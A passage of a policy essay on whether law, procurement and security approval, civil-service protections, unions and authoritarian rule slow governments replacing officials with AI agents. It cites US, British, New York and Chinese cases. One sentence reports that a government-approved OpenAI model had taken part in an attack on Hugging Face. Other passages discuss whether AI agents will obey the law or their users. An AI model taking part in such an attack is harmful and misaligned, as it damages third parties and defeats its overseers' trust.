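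He offers this as a warning because he thinks the result discredits the theory, and he joins Livermore in defending delay and dissent inside the bureaucracy. His argument has a limit, since the right to direct officials' discretion does not include a right to break statutes. DiNapoli adds that the Constitution reserves some acts, such as approving a bill, to the president in person, and asks whether AI agents that replaced cabinet members would count as constitutional officers. That might protect a few dozen top government posts, but it would not protect the clerks and guards below them.

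O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that Congress fund government AI agents only if the government first shows that the agents refuse to break a core set of laws, at least where they investigate, prosecute or imprison people. This would replace a duty on officials with a duty on machines, and the protection would be only as reliable as the test the agents had to pass. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the idea, accepts the aim but argues that nobody can write legality into a trained model the way they would write a rule into ordinary code.

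### Which rules bind a ruler who controls the courts or the legislature?

A ruler can free himself from a directive by issuing a new one. An American president needs nobody's consent to change the DHS policy or Directive 3000.09. A British minister can narrow the meaning of human involvement through regulations, which Parliament can reject but seldom does.

Statutes last longer if the legislature is independent. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 255 House seats and 55 in the Senate including allied independents, and will take control in January (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). They can pass limits on government AI, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Rozenshtein calls this the main obstacle to new restrictions, and adds that a president can read a statute narrowly or classify the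 systems it covers. Conditions on funding are stronger than a separate bill because a president who vetoes them also loses the money.

A ruler who controls the legislature can remove most of these barriers. He can pass the authorising law that Article 22 and the German rule call for, and he can remove officials' discretion from a benefits statute. An EU government cannot repeal the GDPR alone, so its safeguards would remain, but citizens enforce them through national regulators and courts. If the ruler controls those too, a claimant who is refused has nobody to uphold his rights. Even in Australia, which has independent courts, Robodebt lasted more than two years after a tribunal member first ruled against it.

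A soldier's or official's duty to refuse an unlawful order is harder to remove by legislation, because people can act on it before any judge has ruled, and some will do so even if the law no longer requires it. A president can reduce the threat of punishment for obeying by promising pardons for federal crimes, but he has to make that promise to people who might repeat it. He can avoid the risk of refusal or disclosure by giving the order to a machine. Few rules in force in late 2026 would stop him from doing so in the army or the intelligence services, where most laws on automated decisions don't apply.

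## How much delay do purchasing and security approval cause?

Even where no law requires a human official, an agency that wants software to do an official's work has to buy it and check that it is secure. Both steps take time, even when everyone involved wants the software.

### From the budget to a working system

Suppose a US federal agency wants an AI agent to process disability claims. It needs money first, and Brookings noted that the budget process starts a year and a half before the money arrives. The agency can skip this wait if it can pay from funds it already has. Once it has the money, it has to describe what it wants, invite bids and choose a supplier. Reliable figures for how long an AI tender takes are scarce. Collins (2026) writes in *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* that officials told the auditors they had too few data scientists to judge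 companies' proposals and struggled to understand what AI would cost. Some agencies use agreements that fall outside the main federal purchasing rules.

Many AI products run on the supplier's computers, so the next step is usually the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services for the whole government. Under its traditional process, a company had to assemble a package of hundreds or thousands of pages, hire an outside assessor and find an agency willing to sponsor it, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which runs the programme, reported that authorizations took more than a year on average in mid-2024 but about five weeks by August 2025. However, FedRAMP (2025) counts from submission to authorization, which leaves out the time a company spends preparing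 its package and looking for a sponsor.

The agency then has to issue its own authorization to operate, the formal decision that a system is secure enough to use. *Outpaced* (Carroll 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that this decision covers the people and procedures of a particular mission as well as the software. An agency that has authorized a chatbot to draft letters therefore can't simply use it to decide claims.

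Tony Brannum, a technology official at the Department of Agriculture, put the federal average for security approval at 210 days, according to MeriTalk's *OMB, NIST push changes to speed ATO approvals across agencies*. He said his own department had cut it to two months in some cases. Carroll searched public and internal government records for benchmarks and found none for the whole process or any stage of it, so 210 days is one official's figure rather than an audited average. Estimates vary widely because people use different start and end points.

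Agencies have known for years that they could approve systems faster. *Taking the ATO process from 6 months to 30 days* (2018) describes how 18F, a technology team inside the GSA, made that cut for its own systems. If Brannum is right, the average approval still takes about seven months, so the improvement hasn't spread.

Nick Polk, OMB's director of cybersecurity, described a less visible kind of delay at the same event as Brannum: "Nobody ever says no, but nobody ever says 'yes'". A supplier can fix the fault that led to a refusal but can do little when no decision comes, so an undecided application can keep software out indefinitely even though no rule forbids it.

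### How the government has tried to go faster

FedRAMP's newer process, called 20x, drops the sponsor requirement and replaces much of the paperwork with security indicators that companies can report almost continuously. According to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, 20x took more than 17 months from its announcement to produce the first certification under its final rules, which was at a new entry level. By early November 2026, the AI company Perplexity had become the first to earn a full certification at the middle level, which is the most common. About 26 other services, including ChatGPT and Gemini, held certifications from the pilot phase, and nearly 100 products were in the queue.

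No product had a FedRAMP 20x certification at the highest level. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that a pilot for that level was due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the old certification route stays open until June 2027. Agencies also have to accept the new certificates, and FedTech reported in May 2026 that most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package.

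In April 2025, OMB tried to speed up purchasing with two memoranda that told agencies to remove obstacles to AI and buy it more efficiently. It also required them to share lessons from their purchases in a common online repository. Collins reports that four large buyers, including the GSA, could not comply because their internal policies stopped them from collecting the lessons.

The GSA also negotiated low prices. In August 2025 it announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for a year at $1 per agency, so agencies did not have to wait for a budget. They have to wait again when such offers end. According to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*, GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal use of AI to slow for eight to ten months as agencies start paying full price. Suppliers often charge by the amount of data a model processes, so costs can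 rise steeply once a whole agency uses it.

The Pentagon set the most ambitious target. In January 2026 a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered its AI office to get the latest models to staff within 30 days of public release. It also set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the military and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

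GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, is an early test of the target. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. In June 2026 OpenAI expected to join in early July (Konkel and Kelley 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Both models arrived on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), nearly nine months after the original promise and almost eight after the 30-day order. A dispute over contract terms kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform.

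Security testing may account for part of the wait. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) cites a former defence official who said that preparing a model for GenAI.mil involves security testing with two agencies, including the National Security Agency.

The target looks more realistic for suppliers that already have approval. In August 2026, agencies gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through a version of ChatGPT that FedRAMP had already authorized (Kelley 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). Only weeks earlier, one of the models had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. FedRAMP checks the security of a service, so its approval is little evidence that a new model inside the service will obey its users. Because the approval covers the service, a supplier may face the long delay only once, when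 it first enters government, and can then update its models much faster.

### Giving staff a chatbot and connecting an agent

This faster route helps mostly with chatbots. Gleason, the federal technology official who described health staff as lacking agents in November 2026, said that getting access to a model was only "one step". According to MeriTalk, she expects the real change to come from connecting the model to the place where the work happens. An agent that processed disability claims would have to read medical files, enter a decision and order a payment. The agency would need a new authorization, because this is a different mission from drafting letters, and would have to make the agent work with its old record systems.

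GenAI.mil shows how widely an AI tool can be used before it is approved for sensitive work. By July 2026 it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report of remarks by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Officials hoped to extend it to higher classification levels, but at the end of August it was still limited to unclassified work, and the department was developing AI for classified networks separately. Navy guidance also forbids users to enter personal or health information, so an agent could summarise a policy on disability pay but could not decide a sailor's claim.

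Staff can still lose leverage to a tool with such limits. The Pentagon told Congress that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete order for a military exercise in six weeks. Military Times reports that the job usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. This is the department's own account of a single exercise, but if other headquarters could do the same, commanders would need far fewer planners. They could partly replace staff who work close to the command of troops without connecting an agent to anything sensitive.

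### What a year's delay does

Brannum's 210 days and FedRAMP's five weeks add up to about eight months, and a tender could bring the total to a year. Suppose approval takes 12 months, and the length of task that the best AI can finish doubles every four months, slightly slower than METR's latest estimate. A newly approved model is then three doublings behind, so the best model can finish tasks eight times as long. If the best model can finish tasks that take a person 40 hours, the approved one can finish tasks that take a person five hours.

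A year later the best model can handle 320-hour tasks and the approved one 40-hour tasks, so the gap has grown from 35 hours to 280. But an agency that wants to replace its claims staff needs only a model that can do their work. If that work requires an 80-hour horizon, the best model gets there in four months and the approved one in 16. If it requires 160 hours, they get there in eight months and 20. Approval delays the agency by 12 months whatever fixed horizon the work requires, but it doesn't prevent the replacement.

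These horizons are measured at a 50% success rate, and an agency would want far better odds before it removed its staff. That stricter standard delays the date on which the best model qualifies, but the agency still gets a qualifying model 12 months after that date. Faster progress brings both dates forward. If horizons doubled every two months, the best model's horizon would be 64 times as long as the approved model's, but the approved model would reach 80 hours in 14 months instead of 16.

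A fast track that cut approval from 12 months to one would shrink the ratio between the best and the approved model from eight to about 1.2, but would bring substitution forward by only 11 months. Slow approval therefore gives little extra time to people who rely on staff as a safeguard. A Congress sits for two years, so a 12-month lag could begin and end before the next election.

The delay could become more like a barrier if an agency restarted approval each time a better model appeared. If a new model came out every four months and approval took 12 months, the agency would never finish. Agencies can avoid this by authorizing a service and letting the supplier update it, or by using an older model that is already good enough, if the supplier still offers it.

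### Britain's lighter checks

Britain has no equivalent of FedRAMP. Companies selling cloud services through its G-Cloud purchasing scheme describe their own security measures against published principles, and each department decides whether they are good enough. This doesn't seem to have made adoption much faster. Microsoft began selling its Copilot assistant to large companies in November 2023, and the British government started its main trial, with 20,000 civil servants, 11 months later, at the end of September 2024. That is close to the one-year delay in the American example. The government may have had other reasons to wait, such as cost or doubts about the product, and one assistant is weak evidence. Still, the comparison suggests that abolishing a central security review would not remove most of the delay.

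British departments have trouble connecting AI to their records too. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2025 that an estimated 28% of central government systems were outdated.

### Do the checks protect anything?

Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, blames the way officials apply rules more than the rules themselves. One example is the federal information security law, which offers a menu of about 300 controls from which a technical team should choose the ones that suit its project. But several layers of managers have to approve the launch. Most of them can't judge which controls matter, and each would have to answer for an omission, so teams have to implement all 300. This adds months or even years and leaves less time for testing.

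She also argues that each new safeguard interacts badly with older ones. The Biden administration's rules on AI called for studies of how a system affected different groups, but privacy and paperwork laws made the data for those studies hard to collect. The rules also called for public consultation. She thought this would be "a death sentence" if agencies ran it like formal rule-making, which takes four years on average, because the technology would be out of date after four months. At the doubling rate above, a four-year wait would leave an agency 12 doublings behind, a factor of 4,096. That would defeat the purpose of a project that needs the newest model, but a project that needs only a fixed level of capability would just be four years late. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the security law and the habits Pahlka describes remain.

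The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says the paperwork doesn't make systems more secure and lets insecure old ones run longer. Delay can also lead to deaths in a war. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because critical software fixes were "sitting on the shelf" awaiting authorization.

Carroll nevertheless rejects a proposal from a Pentagon advisory board to skip checks before authorization, arguing that no fine can undo a leak of sensitive data from a system that nobody assessed. Agencies also tend to underestimate the risks of their own projects. GAO assessed 53 large IT investments and found 24 of them riskier than the agencies had rated them, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Better IT Dashboard Investment Risk Ratings*. Open tenders slow purchasing, but they make it harder for an official to steer a contract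 to a friend, and they give the agency time to ask whether it could ever leave the supplier.

AI could speed up some of these checks without abolishing them. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is testing agents that would write much of the compliance paperwork. Carroll wants automated attackers to probe systems continuously, so that agencies no longer rely on a one-time checklist. Staff would have less paperwork to write and read, which would shorten the delay, though Carroll warns that people may trust the automated results too readily.

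Approval time also depends on who wants the system. Victoria Yan Pillitteri, who leads cybersecurity work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes the security standards, said at the same event as Brannum that an agency with a pressing mission could issue an authorization "very quickly". The law requires an official to judge the risk but does not require this to take seven months. A claims office with no powerful sponsor may therefore wait for years, while a project that the president or defence secretary cares about gets authorization in weeks, even without a formal emergency.

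DOGE gives some idea of what can happen to the safeguards in such a project. GAO spent 18 months auditing how DOGE handled agencies' data, but could not establish whether the public's data had been protected. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that four agencies gave the auditors incomplete information and two did not engage with them at all.

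## Can civil service protections, unions and resistant officials stop automation?

Purchasing and security rules delay AI as a side effect of serving other purposes. Public employees have a more direct reason to delay it, because it may replace them. Many have legal protection against dismissal and a union to bargain for them. They also know how their jobs are really done, which a government has to learn before it can automate the work.

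### What the law protects

An American federal agency can dismiss a career employee only for a reason such as misconduct or poor performance, and the employee can appeal to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board. New employees are usually on probation and have much weaker protection. An agency that wants to abolish posts uses a formal layoff, called a "reduction in force". The agency normally gives 60 days' notice and decides whom to keep by type of appointment, military service, seniority and performance ratings.

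These rules make layoffs slow, and a manager may lose the people he most wants to keep. But they don't require the agency to keep people doing the work. Lack of work and reorganisation are both lawful grounds for a layoff, so an agency whose software decided claims reliably could abolish the claims jobs.

Unions in most federal agencies cannot bargain over pay, and a 1978 statute lets agencies refuse to bargain over the technology they use. Unions can insist on negotiating how an agency makes a change and what help affected staff get, such as notice or retraining, which slows automation without blocking it. Federal employees commit a crime if they strike. When air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them.

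### New York's ban on replacing staff with AI

New York State's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, forbids agencies to transfer employees' current duties to an AI system, even if nobody loses a job or pay. It also forbids using AI in ways that lead to the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of employees. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), a bill to extend the protections, counts a cut in non-overtime hours, wages or benefits as displacement. The LOADinG Act began as a bill about transparency and human review of automated decisions. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a history by a think tank that opposes the law, reports that the job protections were added three days before both houses passed it.

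New York's legislature kept the LOADinG Act's job protections and dropped most of its other provisions. According to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, it removed the requirements for human review and impact assessments in February 2025. A second act restored part of these requirements in December, but legislators repealed them two months later, before they had taken effect. Over the same period, the job protections spread from state agencies to schools and public universities, and then to counties, cities, towns and villages. The law therefore protects caseworkers' duties but doesn't give New Yorkers a human reviewer when software refuses them a benefit.

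Unions won these terms through politics rather than a contract. The Manhattan Institute reports that the Professional Staff Congress, which represents staff at the City University of New York, worked with the state teachers' union and legislators to draft the extension. CSEA, another large public-sector union, celebrated the result in its leaflet *Legislative Victory* (2026). An officer of a state employees' union told lawmakers that workers needed protection "from losing their jobs to AI systems", according to the Empire Center's *Unions Reprogram NYS to Do Less with More*.

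A dispute in Nassau County shows why a statute is more useful to unions than a contract. In September 2025 CSEA complained to the state labour board that the district attorney's office had cost members overtime by giving case-entry work to automated systems without negotiating. The law did not yet cover counties, so the union had to rely on its contract and bargaining law. A similar complaint today could cite the law's ban on transferring duties, which applies whether or not a contract mentions AI.

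The law covers only systems whose output directly affects the public, and it excludes basic automation, so an assistant that drafts letters for a caseworker to sign may fall outside it. The Manhattan Institute found no reported disputes under the law, so nobody knows how a court would read it. The law expires on 1 July 2028 and, unless the legislature renews it, would delay automation in New York by only a few years.

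The Manhattan Institute argues that the ban on transferring duties also prevents agencies from automating gradually as people retire. That seems right if the remaining staff take over a retired colleague's work. But the ban protects duties that employees "currently" perform, so an agency that left a post empty until the work stopped could argue that nobody was performing those duties and hand them to software. The original act also barred agencies from giving future duties to AI, which might have closed this gap, but legislators deleted that clause before it took effect.

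### How officials resist without a rule

Officials can also slow automation informally, by missing deadlines or complying so narrowly that the order fails. If a manager tells an analyst to hand over a benefits database, she can send the file without mentioning that one of its codes changed meaning in 2011. She has obeyed, but a system built on the file will misread thousands of cases. Such acts are hard to count, so we know more about open resistance.

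In January 2025 David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the US Treasury, refused to give DOGE staff access to the system that makes most federal payments. His superiors put him on leave, he retired, and DOGE got access within days. Unions and a retirees' group sued to keep DOGE out of personal records at the Social Security Administration. A judge barred access in March 2025, and the Supreme Court lifted the ban about 11 weeks later, in June. In August the agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that DOGE staff had copied a database covering more than 300 million people to an insecure cloud server. He resigned the same month.

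These officials and unions won delays of a few days to a few months, though Borges's complaint also gave legislators information they would otherwise have lacked. Most of the individuals who resisted openly soon left. This also happens outside technology. *Trauma, Not Dignity*, a November 2026 essay by the public administration scholar Moynihan, describes Sheri Mecklenburg, a federal prosecutor who accused her politically appointed superior of pushing a case against protesters over her objections and then retired "under protest". Her departure exposed the pressure, but officials who resign give up the chance to refuse again.

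### A model of AI in the bureaucracy

Economists can model the formal protections as limits on what an agency's managers may choose. *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, Cambridge University Press, 2026) does this for an agency with two tiers of staff. Routine workers apply rules, and their tier's output is aN + bA, where N is the number of workers, A is the amount of AI, and a and b are what each unit of labour or AI produces. Because labour and AI are simply added together, AI can completely replace a routine worker. Output stops rising once all the agency's routine work is done. Experts produce cE(1 + sA), where E is the number of experts, c is what each produces without AI, and s measures how much AI helps them. Without experts, this output is zero however much AI the agency buys.

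A politician sets the budget, a ceiling on AI and a minimum number of staff in each tier, and an agency director then chooses staff and AI within those limits. The politician wants good services at low cost, but loses support when unions oppose AI and when staff numbers visibly rise or fall. The director wants a large agency that performs well, but is penalized politically for automating too much. Pay follows fixed scales, and purchasing and security rules cap how much AI the agency can use in any year.

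Suppose the agency has 1,000 routine cases a day, a clerk handles 10 and a unit of AI handles 100. Without AI it needs 100 clerks, and with five units it needs 50. If the rules require it to keep 80, two units of AI can handle the rest, and any more can only help the experts. Pieroni and Rossello Roig conclude that agencies replace routine workers where the minimum isn't binding. Where it is binding, they employ more experts and use AI to assist them. A higher minimum for routine staff also reduces the amount of AI an agency buys or leaves it unchanged. The politician allows AI only if its benefit to services, net of its cost, exceeds the political cost of starting, so adoption should slow before elections.

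The model limits the amount of routine work but not the amount of expert work, so its prediction about experts depends on the agency always having a use for more expert work. If a tribunal instead has a fixed number of appeals and AI makes each lawyer 1.5 times as productive, 67 lawyers can do the work of 100.

Pieroni and Rossello Roig compare the model with records of federal employment from 2019 to 2024. Each occupation has a fixed score for how exposed its tasks are to AI, and an agency's exposure is the average across its staff. When an agency's exposure rose by one standard deviation in a quarter, routine workers' share of its staff fell by 1.42 percentage points and experts' share rose by 1.5. This shift may have little to do with AI, though it looks like reallocation without displacement. Because the scores are fixed, exposure rises only when the mix of jobs changes, so an agency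 that employs fewer cleaners and more analysts will score higher even if it uses no AI. Pieroni and Rossello Roig say that they measure exposure to AI rather than use of it, and they don't claim to show a cause.

Their data also end just before Donald Trump set out to cut the workforce. The model treats visible job losses as politically damaging, but Trump had promised his voters job cuts.

### How the federal workforce shrank

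Trump created DOGE on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and Elon Musk led its early work. UA.News' *US federal government workforce falls to lowest level since 1965*, which relays a Fortune report, says the administration officially disbanded DOGE in November 2025, although the US DOGE Service that Gleason runs still exists. *Workforce Changes*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, reports that the number of federal employees had fallen by 258,108 by September 2026, though that figure is missing some Defense Department records. Moynihan, also using OPM data, puts the loss at about 280,000, or 12.1%, by August.

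Few of the permanent federal employees who left in 2025 were laid off. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, found from OPM records that about 317,000 left, more than twice the usual number, and that formal layoffs accounted for about 9,600 of them, or 3%. A Washington Post analysis covering 18 months, reported in The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Historic Exodus Under Trump Revealed*, found that about 85% of leavers had resigned or retired and that agencies had fired roughly 32,000.

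More employees left through the deferred resignation programme than by any other route. It offered several months of full pay on leave to those who agreed to go, usually by the end of September 2025, and OPM counts 141,084 people who accepted. Moynihan says that it cost more than $10 billion, that nobody established whether it was legal, and that many of those who left had been coerced. An employee who takes the offer because she expects to be fired has no dismissal to appeal.

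Agencies also replaced fewer of the people who left. They made about 81,000 permanent hires in 2025 instead of the usual 167,000, and that shortfall of 86,000 accounts for more than a third of the year's 235,000 fall in staff. Dismissal rules can't stop this replacement by attrition, in which a government shrinks its staff by leaving vacancies empty, because it requires no dismissals.

Attrition is slow unless the government speeds it up. The 2025 departures amounted to nearly 15% of permanent staff, about twice the normal rate. If nobody is replaced, an office that loses 7% of its staff each year takes about nine and a half years to halve, and one that loses 15% takes a little over four. Managers can't choose who leaves, and the most capable may go first because they can find other jobs most easily. But a government that expects AI to take over a job within ten years could stop hiring for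 it now and avoid most of the layoffs.

### Attempts to remove the protections

The administration also tried to weaken the rules themselves. Trump revived a plan to move career officials who influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, where they cannot appeal against dismissal in the usual way. OPM published the final rule in February 2026 and estimated that it would cover about 50,000 posts, roughly 2% of the workforce. This group could include many of the people who decide what an agency automates.

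In March 2025 Trump signed an order that ended collective bargaining at most agencies on national security grounds. CBS News' *Judge orders Bureau of Prisons to restore its union's collective bargaining agreement* reports that in September 2025 the director of federal prisons, acting under this order, cancelled the contract covering about 30,000 staff, complaining that it had "too often slowed or prevented changes". A year later a judge ordered him to restore it, partly because such remarks suggested that his reasons had nothing to do with national security.

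Other rulings have gone both ways. In August 2026 a judge forced the Department of Veterans Affairs to keep its union contracts, but an appeals panel found fault with that ruling in October (Wagner, 2026, *Appeals court seemingly OKs VA’s contested union contract expiration*). Unions had more success fighting layoffs during the government shutdown of 2025. Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'* reports that about 4,200 employees received notices, a court blocked them, and the administration agreed in 2026 to withdraw the policy. But in July 2025 the Supreme Court had let agencies proceed with much larger layoff plans while lawsuits continued, without deciding whether the plans were lawful.

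Lawsuits over the bargaining order itself remained undecided. In November 2026, 20 months after Trump signed it, the government was still asking a California judge to dismiss a challenge by six unions (Brill 2026, *Trump Allowed To Ban Federal Unions, Administration Argues*). Slow courts help whoever acts first, which in this case was the president. The prison officers spent a year without a contract before a judge restored it.

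### Did AI take over the lost work?

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the departed employees' work AI now does, but a rough upper limit can be estimated. A State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week, FedScoop reports. If each of the 1.9 million or so remaining permanent federal employees saved that much, the total would equal the work hours of about 95,000 full-time staff, or 37% of the 258,000 who are gone. Most agencies' tools are too weak to save that much time, and time that diplomats save on drafting can't be used for different work at other agencies, such as inspecting meat plants.

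DOGE automated little. *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, found few successful examples of automation and little cost saving. One of DOGE's AI tools was meant to help abolish about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Abolishing a rule can remove the work of enforcing it, so a government can need fewer officials even if software doesn't take over their jobs.

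According to Haddad's figures, the Department of Veterans Affairs has lost about 2,600 disability claims examiners since January 2025 and hired 19. It also uses decision-support software for these claims, so this is the most plausible example of AI replacing federal staff through attrition. To confirm it, we would need to know whether the department still decides as many claims, and as accurately, as before.

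The evidence from the tax service points the other way. The service lost 31% of its tax examiners in 2025, mostly through deferred resignation, then regained some capacity by hiring 822 in the first eight months of 2026. It would not have needed so many if software had taken over the work. But 821 of the new examiners have temporary or fixed-term jobs without the old protections, so the service can cut their number later by letting their contracts end.

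Elsewhere, the work may not be getting done. The government hired one food inspector between January and August 2026, compared with nearly 300 in a normal year. The remaining inspectors may have covered some of the gap with overtime. Reliable figures for undone work are scarce, partly because inspections that don't happen leave no record.

Agencies have refilled some posts. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that OPM disputed the analysis behind that headline but said about 85% of the leavers had not been replaced. The two figures agree, since 20,600 is about 15% of the 141,084 who took the offer. By November 2026 the transport secretary was telling students "We are begging people to come", UA.News reports, and the government was recruiting 1,000 technical specialists to help agencies adopt AI.

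### Did the protections fail?

A pessimist would say that the protections failed within two years. The government lost about an eighth of its staff, most agencies stopped bargaining with unions, and courts often ruled too late to matter. The few officials who openly refused usually lost their posts. If a determined president could do this before AI could do the staff's work, he could presumably do it more easily afterwards.

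A defender of the protections could reply that the administration had to pay people to leave because firing them was so difficult. The cuts also came before any working substitute existed, which is why agencies are rehiring. On this view, the past two years show that a government can harm itself by removing people it needs, but they don't show that it can do without them.

Dismissal rules made each departure more expensive and changed how people left, but they didn't keep staff numbers from falling. The tax service hired examiners again because it needed the work done, not because a statute protected their posts. Its need for examiners will weaken as software improves. Civil service law will therefore probably delay automation by a few years where a government is in no hurry, and by much less where it is willing to pay for resignations and leave work undone. A ban on transferring duties,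 like New York's, would delay automation for longer, but only while the legislature keeps the ban.

Having fewer staff does not necessarily give those who remain more leverage. Each matters more to the work, but they have watched colleagues lose their jobs and contracts. The clearest sign of leverage is resignations among people the administration wanted to keep. Haddad found that government lawyers were resigning in 2026 at nearly twice the highest rate before 2025, and that three in ten of the new officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which had been recruiting heavily, had already left. Their reasons surely varied, and many may have left over pay or conditions. But resigning is a form of refusal that no president can forbid, and it hinders him as long as he has no machine to do the job.

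## Do authoritarian governments face less friction?

Most of the evidence so far comes from countries where a judge, a legislature or a newspaper can delay a government's plans. But the sceptics' argument is about states in general, and rulers who already govern without such checks might be the most attracted to an AI workforce that obeys them.

### Which obstacles can a ruler remove by order?

A ruler who can dismiss judges at will has little to fear from a claimant who sues over an automated refusal. Organised labour is also little obstacle in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which does not allow trade unions, or in China, which permits only unions under a federation that the Communist Party controls. A ruler or party that controls lawmaking can also repeal any statute that requires a human official.

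Purchasing rules are just as easy to change. On 25 November 2026 the UAE's cabinet added a section on buying AI to the federal government's financial policies, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The cabinet also approved a national strategy for AI agents at the same meeting.

In Michigan and Australia, outside scrutiny helped force governments to stop using faulty systems. A ruler who silences the press and auditors faces less pressure to bring staff back, but he also learns later about mistakes that hurt him.

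An authoritarian ruler can dismiss an official who openly refuses an order, but he has to notice quiet resistance before he can punish it. An analyst in an authoritarian ministry can also hand over a database without mentioning its faults, and admitting a problem may be more dangerous there than in a democracy.

A decree cannot make software more accurate or stop smugglers from fooling cameras. Organisations can also fail to use software that works. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation of a tax department's fraud-detection system. Inspectors confirmed that firms flagged by the system did not exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up. Courts and unions did not cause that delay, so abolishing them would not have ended it.

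### China's "AI civil servants"

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. By early February, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, had built R1 into its systems for more than 20,000 civil servants, Shenzhen Government Online reports. Zhengzhou's Communist Party chief urged senior officials to use such models to support their decisions, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025). *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank that counted 72 provincial and city governments with full deployments by early March. By comparison, the Pentagon took nearly nine months to add ChatGPT to its own platform after promising to do so.

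The first uses were modest. Beijing's "AI civil servant" application answers questions from businesses as they register and fill in forms. In Liaoning province, the head of a complaints hotline's technical department told China Daily (2025) that DeepSeek had raised the share of complaints sent to the right department from about 85% to over 95%. The software takes over the sorting, but the departments still have to resolve the complaints.

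Futian, another Shenzhen district, introduced 70 "AI employees" on 18 February 2025. These are pieces of software, and the number doesn't show that the district closed any posts. Gao Zeng, a district official, said that they could not make decisions independently and were "not defined as AI civil servants", according to Human Resources Online. Each has a human supervisor who is responsible for what it does. Some public servants were still uneasy, and *China welcomes its new 'AI civil servants', but not everyone is happy* (Cai, 2025) reported fears of job losses.

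In March 2026 Futian launched a second version based on OpenClaw, open-source software for building AI agents. Staff could take a full working day to make the first check of an application to change a health permit. The new system reviews seven types of document and gives staff a draft opinion within minutes, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026). It also sorts and analyses public complaints, which used to take employees up to a month. That is a lot of labour, so the system may be partly replacing staff. But the permit figure measures waiting time, as the American figures for veterans' claims do, and the article doesn't give staff numbers before and after.

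Regular use may also fall well short of what governments announced. Many local governments bought DeepSeek as an "all-in-one machine", a computer sold with the model installed. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarises an investigation of this market by the Chinese outlet Leiphone. Interest collapsed within months, and only one leading manufacturer reported a repeat order, for two machines. Suppliers often announced that a system was ready before they had adapted it. Ding thinks the early buyers in local government and state-owned companies wanted to "check a box" so they could boast of having adopted DeepSeek. An order to adopt AI can therefore produce much more reported adoption than regular use, especially where nobody outside the government can check.

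The central government seems to have recognised this problem. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued that October with the national planning commission, warn departments against "digital formalism", including "forced or ineffective usage". The guidelines tell county governments to use the models of the level above them instead of building their own. They give large models a "supportive" role and list manual review as one way to check the models' output for the public.

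These rules resemble Western policies on human oversight, but they do not entitle a claimant to a human decision. The guidelines describe themselves as a "basic reference" that the government will adjust as the technology develops, so the next edition could drop the word "supportive". The current edition already encourages departments to explore AI agents and robots.

Security worries also slowed adoption in China. Days after Futian launched its new system, the authorities warned government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office devices (Bloomberg Law, *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies*, 2026). At about the same time, local governments in Yixing and Shaoxing were deploying agents built on OpenClaw (Zhang, *Local governments in China adopt OpenClaw-based AI 'agent' for administrative work*, 2026).

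The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason not to replace people quickly. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says in The Business Times' *China's AI push has led to problems* that the Party is sensitive to anything that could disrupt social stability, including job losses to AI.

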